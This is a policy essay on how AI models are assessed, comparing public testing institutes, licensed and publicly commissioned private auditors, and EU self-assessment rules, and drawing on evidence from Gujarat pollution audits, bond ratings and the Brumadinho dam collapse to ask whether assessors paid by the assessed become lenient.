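The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a Commerce Department division that assesses the safety of new AI models. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and said it had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

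AI testing in the United States is formally voluntary. The White House finalised a testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Outsiders therefore could not check what the labs had agreed to or what the government would do with a bad result.

Still, an American lab may find it hard to refuse the White House. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such pressure can get testers access, but it depends on who is in office and what they want.

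The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, has also launched its own evaluation platform. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. Keeping test data private makes it less likely that a model was trained on the questions.

#### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of these bodies because it is part of the Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office.

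These powers do not amount to a test before every release. Smuha and Yeung point out that developers may carry out the Act's required evaluations themselves and do not need a licence. The office can demand answers from a developer, but a model may already have millions of users by the time the office does so.

#### Germany and France

Germany's institute for AI safety and security in Berlin is too new to have a record that could support either side of the argument.

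France already has a large public laboratory, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), which tests everything from measuring instruments to medical equipment. LNE evaluates AI for public programmes and belongs to France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. It also sells tests and certification to companies, so a state-owned assessor can still be chosen and paid by the companies whose products it assesses.

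### Private assessors under public control

Governments can use private expertise without leaving the whole arrangement to the lab. The main designs differ in who picks the assessor and who pays it.

| Design | Who does the testing | Who picks the tester | Who pays for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing | A state institute | The state | Usually taxpayers |
| Public commission | A private firm | The state | Taxpayers, or labs through a fee or levy |
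| Licensing | A private firm with a state licence | The lab | The lab |
| Oversight of auditors | A private auditor | The lab | The lab |

#### Public commission

Under public commission, a government hires a private tester and receives the report, so a lab that dislikes the findings cannot replace the tester with a more lenient one. The AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and the TÜV association has proposed a similar arrangement for frontier models.

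The American center already works with private companies on test methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported that the data company Scale had released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought about 49% of Scale in 2025. A government that commissions private work therefore has to check who owns its contractors and who their other clients are.

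Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a version for Britain. Some uses of AI, such as running the electricity grid, may need domestic testers that meet a very high standard. The institute would help write the requirements, the accreditation body UKAS would check which firms met them, and government departments could buy from those firms. This would give good testers a steady income that did not come from frontier labs. The plan would also take the institute beyond security research, so ministers would have to widen its mandate. The extra work could distract its technical staff from testing.

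#### Licensed verifiers

Under a licensing scheme, the state sets the results it wants and licenses private bodies to verify them. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate such bodies and given some legal protection to developers they certified. Licensing would keep out incompetent firms and let the state revoke a firm's licence.

The lab would still choose among the licensed verifiers, so a verifier might attract clients by being lenient. The state would have to notice this and revoke the licence. It would need enough experts of its own to tell an efficient verifier from a lenient one, which brings back part of the hiring problem that licensing is supposed to solve.

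#### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created this non-profit in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies including Enron. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its rules. The board inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies, and it can fine a firm or bar it from such audits. Levies on listed companies and brokers provide most of its money.

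Suppose an auditor spends only one afternoon reviewing an AI lab's cyberattack tests, then reports that they were sound. Inspectors from the new body could later read the auditor's working papers, see how little it had done and revoke its accreditation. Knowing this, the auditor would have a reason to do the work properly. Brundage and colleagues want the body to be outside government so that it can keep up with the industry.

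This design keeps the client-pays model, in which listed companies hire and pay their own auditors. The board only makes it riskier for an auditor to go easy on a client. The scholars' complaint about private judgement would therefore remain, although a public authority would have approved the standards the auditors applied.

### Britain's roadmap for private assurance

The British government has so far concentrated on improving the private market. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in AI assurance, which add about £1 billion a year to the economy and employ an estimated 12,500 people. Independent third parties make up a fairly small part of this market. The government thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion a year by 2035, so it has an economic reason as well as a safety reason to help.

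#### What the government thinks is wrong

Customers cannot easily tell a good assessor from a bad one. Some certificates for AI assurance skills exist, but in September 2025 no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. The roadmap also cites World Privacy Forum research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Firms also struggle to find staff who know machine learning, law and governance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. It also found that auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society, which a technical check would not cover.

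Even a well-trained assessor may not get the information it needs. Clients worry about trade secrets, and some do not know which documents an assessor needs and fear handing over too much. The market also gives companies little incentive to invest in new test methods, even though AI keeps changing.

#### Why people came before firms

The government considered three ways to raise quality. It could support professional standards for the individuals who do the work, certify the processes that assessors use, or accredit the assessors themselves. It left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap.

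It chose professional standards as the first step because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Best practice for testing AI is still emerging, so certifying a process might give the impression that experts agree when they don't. Certification can also make it harder for a firm to change its methods, and it can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity scheme, certification took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off.

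Accreditation is similarly difficult because assessors' work varies. One assessor may test a hospital's diagnostic software for bias while another reviews a bank's AI policies, and few standards exist that UKAS could use to check both. The government did see some promise in accredited certificates for assessors' own management systems.

On professional standards, the roadmap starts with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills required and a list of the information assessors need. A certification or registration scheme for individuals would come later, possibly beginning with auditors. The government decided that a regulated professional body would be premature.

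This order makes sense if incompetence is the main problem, but it does less to make assessors independent. A qualified auditor might refuse to soften a finding to avoid breaking the profession's code, but a voluntary code gives the auditor's employer no new reason to support that refusal. The roadmap does not change who chooses or pays the assessor.

#### What has happened since

The planned consortium now exists. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the work on professional standards, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the technology trade association techUK. The association leads an industry advisory group, and the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead the work on innovation and measurement. The association's role should keep the plans practical, but many of the companies it represents may one day be assessed themselves.

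The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. The fund is one-sixth of what the AI Security Institute receives in a year. UKAS has continued its project to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, so accreditation is moving ahead where a suitable standard exists.

### Problems with relying on the state

#### Losing access

The British institute's voluntary access to models proved fragile in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. An American official said that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied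 to every new frontier model.

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It later reversed that decision, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October. The British institute had lost access for 17 days, which is a short time for a government but long enough for a developer to release a model and sign up a great many users.

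A private evaluator could lose access in the same way, so the episode does not favour private testing. The obvious remedy is a law requiring labs to cooperate. The EU can make cooperation a condition of selling a model in its very large market, and Britain could try something similar in its smaller one. But such a law would have less force over a model that a lab uses only inside its American offices.

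#### Hiring experts

Governments pay less than AI companies, which adds to the hiring problems that Brundage and colleagues describe. But Britain's institute has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research have employees between them, even though it pays less than the private sector. Interesting work, early access to models and a public purpose seem to partly make up for the lower pay.

Many of these people come from the companies whose models they test. The institute's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This experience is valuable, but it creates the same familiarity threat that private specialists face.

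#### Governments' own interests

A government may want its AI industry to succeed as much as a certifier wants to keep a client. Britain is investing £1.6 billion in its AI capabilities, including £500 million directly in British AI firms. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a single package meant both to help home-grown AI firms grow and to keep the country safe from threats. If the institute found a dangerous flaw in an AI system made by a company the state had invested in, ministers would have a financial and political reason to keep it quiet.

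The American case is more worrying because the center has stopped publishing and its staff now report informally to the White House. Officials may have good security reasons for secrecy, but the public cannot tell whether the government withheld a report to protect the country or an American company.

A law could give a public tester a fixed budget, a leader whom ministers cannot easily dismiss and a duty to publish. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to put the American center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Legal status would make the center harder to abolish, but it would protect the center's findings only if the law also stopped politicians from interfering with them.

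Testing by several countries would help too, since a British institute has less reason than an American one to protect an American lab. Private auditors could provide another check, and Brundage and colleagues want them to be free of political as well as commercial influence.

The AI Act addresses an especially awkward case, in which a public authority must assess AI that the state itself buys. The market surveillance authority that assesses face recognition for the police must be the country's data protection authority or another body with the same legal guarantees of independence. The assessor is therefore public but does not take orders from the ministry that runs the police.

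## The case for letting companies assess themselves

EU legislators let providers assess most high-risk AI systems themselves, whereas critics of private certifiers want the state to do more of the checking. In the AI Act's preamble, the legislators reasoned that professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and that AI systems outside products carry different kinds of risk. They therefore limited outside assessment, at least for an initial phase.

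This reason would weaken as assessors learned more about AI. But they learn mainly by assessing, and internal control gives them nothing to assess, so the initial phase could last a long time. Other arguments for self-assessment do not depend on how new the field is.

### The main arguments

The provider usually knows its system best. At the company that ranks job applicants, the engineers know which CVs they left out of the training data and what they changed last week. An outsider would need weeks to learn this, at the company's expense, and by then the tool might have changed again. This is a good reason to have the provider run the tests, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether the results are good enough, since its engineers also know which results would delay the launch.

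Even people who want to keep notified bodies doubt that all of them are ready for AI. Olbrechts (2026), writing for the device makers' association MedTech Europe, says in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that not all notified bodies have the necessary skills. An assessor without those skills would take up the client's time and give the public false confidence.

A shortage of assessors also causes queues. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), from a trade association for digital industries, cites an estimate that only about 20 of 44 notified bodies for medical devices plan to seek designation under the AI Act. The association says that when the EU last tightened its device rules, certification times rose from 9–12 months to 12–24 months and costs rose by 260%. Delays can harm patients in ways that recall statistics don't record. If software that finds tumours reaches hospitals a year late, some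 patients will be diagnosed too late.

Small firms have fewer products over which to spread the cost. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that a manufacturer with 50 employees that adds an AI safety component would pay nearly €600,000 at first and €150,000 a year after that. It also estimates a total of €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million manufacturers, an average of about €14,000 each, so few of them can face costs close to those of the 50-person firm. Both estimates cover the full cost of complying with two sets of rules. A company that assessed itself would still pay much of this, including the cost of documentation and tests.

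Finally, the law can punish failure afterwards. A provider that wrongly declares its system compliant risks a large fine, and people it harms may be able to sue. These risks give the provider a reason to test properly, without making every careful company wait for an assessor. The argument holds only if someone notices the harm, the company can pay for it, and an authority is able to investigate.

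### The dispute over medical devices

Medical device makers have argued the points about delay and duplication most strongly. They want device law alone to determine what a notified body checks. They are not asking to assess all their products themselves, since that law would still require a notified body to assess most AI devices.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act would then no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could add AI requirements to device law, and would have to "take into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when doing so. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the rules for Section B as light-touch. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, expects significant parts of the AI Act to return through device law (*EU AI Act exemptions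 for medical devices*).

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move all Section A products to Section B as part of the AI omnibus, but the negotiators' deal of 7 May kept medical devices in Section A, as the law firm Taylor Wessing reported. A separate bill to reform device law kept the question open. The Parliament's health committee approved its version on 3 December (RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The TÜV-Verband responded the same day with a warning about exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept the move in some form. Member states' governments also adopted their position in December, and they still had to agree on a common text with the Parliament.

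#### What the device makers say

Olbrechts gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety throughout the product's life, so he thinks a separate route for the AI would repeat that work without adding a meaningful safety check.

The two laws also use different concepts. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the AI Act requires a maker to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while device law accepts a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. For example, a maker might tune its cancer-detection software to miss fewer tumours, even though it then raises more false alarms. That decision could be easier to defend under device law than under the AI Act. The laws also define a major change differently, so the same software update might require a new assessment under only one of them.

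In BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), German device makers warn that safe, established products could disappear from the European market because the system for assessing them does not work. They want to add to device law only the AI requirements it does not already cover.

The complaint about conflicting definitions seems fair, but the one about duplicate procedures is weaker. DIGITALEUROPE says a manufacturer must run two assessments that cannot be merged, but later in the same document it describes how the AI Act provides for a single one. Team-NB, whose members carry out these assessments, says the choice of section would not change the requirements developers must meet, since those requirements would otherwise have moved into device law. But Team-NB shares the manufacturers' worry about bottlenecks, and warns that applying the AI Act in full may force device assessors to go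 through a new designation.

#### What the testing firms answer

The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) calls the proposal a "sector exit" and repeated the warning in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), when EU health ministers met in September. Its main evidence comes from TÜV AI.Lab, which found that 11 of the 12 product laws in Section A contain no AI-specific requirements. DIGITALEUROPE replies that this describes the law today and that the Commission would add the requirements. But a device could reach patients before the Commission did so. The testing industry expects such a gap to last five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE disputes this because the Commission can adopt these rules without a full legislative procedure. Olbrechts accepts that there is a risk of a gap and wants the Commission to act quickly.

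The TÜV-Verband's press release *Medizinprodukte* also warns that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits, which matter because manufacturers can tidy up before an audit they expect. Instead of lowering requirements for everyone, the TÜV-Verband proposes less checking and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. This would address some of the complaints about cost, but not those of new firms, which have no record yet.

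#### Who would gain

Both sides have money at stake. Some TÜV companies are notified bodies for medical devices. Their association, TÜV-Verband, lists protecting the system of independent testing among its goals in its German lobbying register entry, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2024). It also opposes abolishing recertification, which brings assessors repeat business.

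Manufacturers would save fees and time. DIGITALEUROPE says it does not want to eliminate any conformity assessment, but it expects costs to "drop dramatically" once better standards for each sector let manufacturers assess themselves where product law allows it. Some of the savings would therefore come from hiring fewer outside assessors. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) supports the move to Section B and objects to a rule that puts medical software into higher risk classes. Self-certification is mostly limited to the lowest class, so relaxing the classification rule would probably let more software makers avoid a notified body.

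The German Medical Association (2026) sells neither devices nor assessments, and it supports the reform's general aims. It would still prefer to keep devices under the AI Act's main requirements. Failing that, it wants the Commission to "include" those requirements in device law, because the wording "take into account" would allow weaker ones. It points out that device law places no duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. The AI Act requires them, for example, to assign someone to oversee the system. Many of the Act's duties for deployers would fall on hospitals and medical practices, so the association is asking to keep rules that would burden the places where doctors work.

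The doctors also want the move to wait until the replacement rules are in force. This would close the gap that worries the testing firms and fits with Olbrechts's call for clear application dates. The manufacturers have little reason to refuse if they mean to keep the same level of protection.

The reform would also weaken the argument that liability can replace checks before sale. The German Medical Association argues that patients need stronger liability rules if legislators relax those checks. The Commission's proposal instead removes manufacturers' duty to have enough financial cover for claims and the joint liability of foreign manufacturers' EU representatives. Financial cover matters because a right to sue a bankrupt manufacturer is worth little. When the maker of the faulty PIP breast implants went bankrupt, women in France received compensation because French law had required the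 company to have insurance, but the policy did not cover women elsewhere.

### A self-certified emotion-recognition system

Careful self-assessment can improve a system. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried it on the software behind an art installation. A webcam records a visitor watching a film, the software classifies the visitor's expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film changes in response.

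The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It works like a detailed questionnaire and covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Nobody was still developing the original software, so they first rebuilt it as closely as they could. They assessed the rebuilt version for reliability and fairness, fixed the faults and assessed it again.

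| Measure | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (uncertainty; the maximum for four emotions is about 1.39) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Labels for gender, race and age | None | Added |

A model with no idea which of the four emotions was correct would have a confidence of 25%, so the first version was almost completely unsure of its answers. This was not visible in the original accuracy figure. The researchers built a larger model and added more photographs, including some altered to imitate bad lighting and head coverings. They also labelled the people in the photographs so that they could compare groups. The two versions were tested on different mixes of images, so their accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, but the increase in confidence is large. It may even be too large, since the new model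 is 79% sure on average but right only 68% of the time.

The second assessment also shows how much freedom an assessor has when judging its own work. Accuracy was 7.85 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than for the best, which Autischer and colleagues considered acceptable. For people over 70, accuracy was 45.6%. They did not correct this because they could not find more photographs and older people were not the installation's main audience, and they concluded that the system met the fairness criteria. They disclosed the result and said that other uses would require a fix. This reasoning is probably fine for an art installation, but a company with a deadline to launch a hiring tool could apply it to older applicants, with no journal readers to check its numbers.

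The assessment did not cover the other four areas for lack of time, and an independent certifier would have provided additional validation, according to the paper. Passing the catalogue does not establish compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor the Act's assessment procedure. A company selling an emotion recognition system might need a notified body anyway, because such systems also fall under biometrics.

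### Whether authorities can check afterwards

Self-assessment depends on market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on sale. In *Market surveillance*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, says it examines samples of AI products and technical documents, follows up complaints and takes measures when it finds violations.

Each EU country had to designate at least one such authority by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can take legal action against countries that didn't. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations. Ireland was an exception. Euronews (2025) reported that it had designated some 15 authorities and described itself as one of the few countries fully ready.

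Progress was slow after that. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. By 17 June, the non-profit Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another 12 had partly done so, and six had designated neither.

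A law firm's count is much more encouraging. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* says that member states did send in their lists. The total can include regulators of banks, insurers and many other fields that existed long before the AI Act. Using these regulators makes some sense, because an authority that already knows infusion pumps is better prepared to supervise one that contains AI. BVMed's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2025) explains that a German draft law would make the authorities that already supervise regulated products responsible for the AI in them.

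None of these counts measures how many of the authorities' staff can test an AI system, or how many systems they could examine in a year. The countries have until December 2027, when the first high-risk requirements apply, to hire people who can do this testing. They will need these testers most for systems whose victims do not complain. A patient may notice that a pump has failed, but a 58-year-old whom a hiring tool ranks below younger applicants will probably hear only that the job went to someone else. Unless the authority samples that tool, the company's own assessment may be the only one the tool ever gets.

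## Does payment by the assessed company change the findings?

A company that assesses its own AI and an outsider it hires both have reasons to be lenient, so outside assessment is an improvement only if the outsider is less biased. Nobody seems to have measured that bias in AI assessment. Economists have measured it in pollution auditing and bond rating, and in both the findings depended on who paid. The difference was small for bonds and very large for pollution.

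### How a client can reward leniency

A fixed fee for a single job, paid in advance, gives an assessor little reason to please the client. The incentive comes from the hope of further work, because the client chooses who gets the next job.

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $100,000 each time it assesses a frontier lab's models, and expects to do eight more assessments for that lab over the next few years. The current assessment goes badly for the lab, and the evaluator thinks an honest report would raise the chance of losing the lab as a client by 50 percentage points. The expected cost of honesty is 0.5 × 8 × $100,000, or $400,000. If the evaluator softens the report, there is perhaps a 2% chance that someone will find out, which would cost it $10 million in lawsuits, lost clients and lost accreditation. The expected cost of leniency is therefore 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000, which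 is $200,000 less than the expected cost of honesty.

In general, leniency is profitable when q × B is greater than p × C. q is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing the client, B is the expected profit from that client's future business, p is the chance of exposure, and C is the cost of exposure. The numbers in the example are invented, but they illustrate two ways to make honesty more profitable. If a second evaluator repeated one in five of the tests, p might rise to 20% and the expected cost of leniency to $2 million. Or if somebody other than the lab chose the evaluator for the next job, q would fall to zero, and even a 2% chance of exposure would be enough to make leniency unprofitable.

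C is also limited for a small firm, because an evaluator with $1 million in assets cannot lose $10 million. A large testing firm has much more to lose, since a scandal over AI could make people doubt its lift inspections as well. But the manager who wants to keep the client may weigh the risk differently from the firm's owners, and may have changed jobs by the time anything goes wrong.

Payment by the assessed company can change the findings even when every assessor is honest. Assessors differ in how strict they are, and a client that is free to choose will tend to end up with one whose methods suit it, so lenient assessors get more of the work over time. Brundage and colleagues found that AI evaluators use different threat models and scoring rules, and that what counts as a pass is often implicit. This leaves a lot of room for such selection in AI assurance.

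*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of bond-rating agencies, notes that several papers have found that the payment model affects ratings on average. The study also mentions the usual counterargument, that a company's reputation is worth more to it than any single fee. A rating agency, for example, depends on investors' confidence and so should not risk losing it for one client.

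### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme looked fairly strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

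Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

#### The experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one.

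In the reformed system, each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

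Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same checks at a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was actually coming out of the plants in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
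| Airborne particle readings that back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found 59% of plants above it. Many auditors apparently wrote down a number that would pass without attracting attention. They sometimes did this even when the true figure was very low, probably because inventing a reading costs less than taking one.

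Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the reformed system. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character. At least in Gujarat, auditors could stay impartial when it was in their financial interest, although earlier writers had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find this psychologically impossible.

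#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% where a plant was more than ten times over. Honest reports were therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters, and accurate audits changed behaviour where the regulator was ready to act on them.

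Duflo and colleagues put the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

#### Why nobody can say which reform worked

Every plant in the reformed system received all the changes together, including random assignment, central payment and back-checks. The sample was too small to test each change on a different group of plants, so the experiment cannot separate their effects or prove that central payment works on its own.

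The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, when reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the comparison is between years rather than between randomly chosen groups. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

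The researchers doubt that adequate pay, back-checks or random assignment would do much alone. Without back-checks, a well-paid auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, which would work against the back-checks. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

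### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Gujarat was an extreme case, with cheap audits and little supervision. Bond ratings are a test of the same question among large, well-known firms. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974.

Those four years made a comparison possible. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the same bonds lower on average. After S&P also started charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a general change in the bond market cannot explain the rise.

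Ratings rose for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees and for weaker borrowers with more to gain from a good rating, but not across the board. In an earlier summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average increase at about 20% of one rating category. That lowered an issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which was worth $51,000 a year in 1974. The effect was modest, and far less serious than the invented readings in Gujarat.

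The rise in ratings under issuer payment may not have been a bias. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that ratings rose because paying issuers share more private information with the agency. He found that the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults.

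Both explanations could be partly right. An agency that talks to the borrower may hear good news that outsiders miss, and may also hesitate to mark down a client that pays well. Ratings rose where more money was at stake, which fits the second explanation better, although weak borrowers may also have the most to explain in private.

Bonsall's argument matters for AI, where access is scarce and evaluators usually get it through a contract with the lab. An evaluator paid by the lab may know more than an independent one who can only use the public product. But a law can require a lab to give access to an evaluator paid by someone else, which would avoid the conflict of interest.

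Ratings paid for by their users are not necessarily neutral either. In a study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings were biased according to their investor client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

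### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing at least 270 people. The mine belonged to the mining company Vale. The Brazilian Report notes that TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as safe four months earlier. A Brazilian subsidiary of the German group issued the declaration.

Those facts are not in serious dispute. What the assessors knew, and whether Vale's money influenced them, is still a matter of allegation.

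The most detailed allegations of auditor shopping come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2022), which sued Vale for misleading investors. It accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent dam stability certificates from 2016 onwards. According to the complaint, Vale removed auditors who refused to comply and pressured others. One auditor allegedly promised to declare dams stable in return for lucrative contracts if Vale took some long-term corrective measures. The SEC alleged that both sides knew these measures could not remove the immediate danger.

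If that is true, the assessor was right to refuse, and Vale then bypassed the refusal. A strict assessor could protect the people below the dam only if Vale could not hire a replacement. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022) reported that Vale denied the allegations. Vale settled the case in 2023 without a trial. TÜV SÜD was not a defendant.

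#### The cases against TÜV SÜD

About 1,500 survivors, relatives and other claimants are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for roughly €600 million. They argue that if the subsidiary had refused the declaration, the authorities would have evacuated the area and people would not have gone to work in the mine. Knauth (2026) reports in *Unfall* that the court planned to hear two Brazilian engineers and one German engineer over three days in December 2026. The first witness said he faces criminal proceedings in Brazil and that people there saw the German engineer as a kind of superior.

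The claimants' lawyer says Brazilian employees had doubts about the dam and showed the German engineer a presentation, and that the decision to certify followed immediately. TÜV SÜD has always denied liability and says the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. Its lawyers declined to comment during the December hearing.

The judges have not decided the case. They now have to consider whether the German parent company is responsible for what happened in Brazil, and the technical reports they ordered had not arrived by late November, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (KNA, 2026).

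In Brazil, the criminal trial of employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD began in February 2026. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019 but have not brought charges. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint, warns that the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029.

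One disaster cannot show how often payment changes a finding, because correct refusals to certify unsafe dams get little publicity. But Brumadinho weakens two common reassurances. Size is probably the established firms' best claim to independence from AI clients, but TÜV SÜD was already a very large firm with thousands of other clients when its subsidiary signed the declaration. Liability is also a slow deterrent. Nearly eight years after the collapse, the Munich court has not decided whether TÜV SÜD owes the claimants anything, and a manager weighing a contract today may not give much thought to a judgment a decade away.

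### Other ways to pay assessors

In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for the labs' contracts could turn auditing into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The money could instead come from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in risky settings, or a levy on the whole industry. They think there is too little evidence to recommend any of these and call for research.

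#### A shared pool

The labs could easily afford a levy. If six of them each paid $2 million a year, it could fund twelve AAL-2 audits annually at $1 million each, the minimum estimated by Brundage and colleagues.

But if each lab could still pick its auditor and send the bill to the pool, auditors would compete to please the labs just as before. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat. It also matters who runs the pool, because an industry body would answer to the labs, which might all prefer auditors who don't delay releases.

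#### Assignment by lot

Random assignment removes the reward for leniency most directly, because the auditor's report doesn't affect who gets the next contract. It also removes the reward for good work, so it needs another check on quality, such as Gujarat's back-checks and bonuses.

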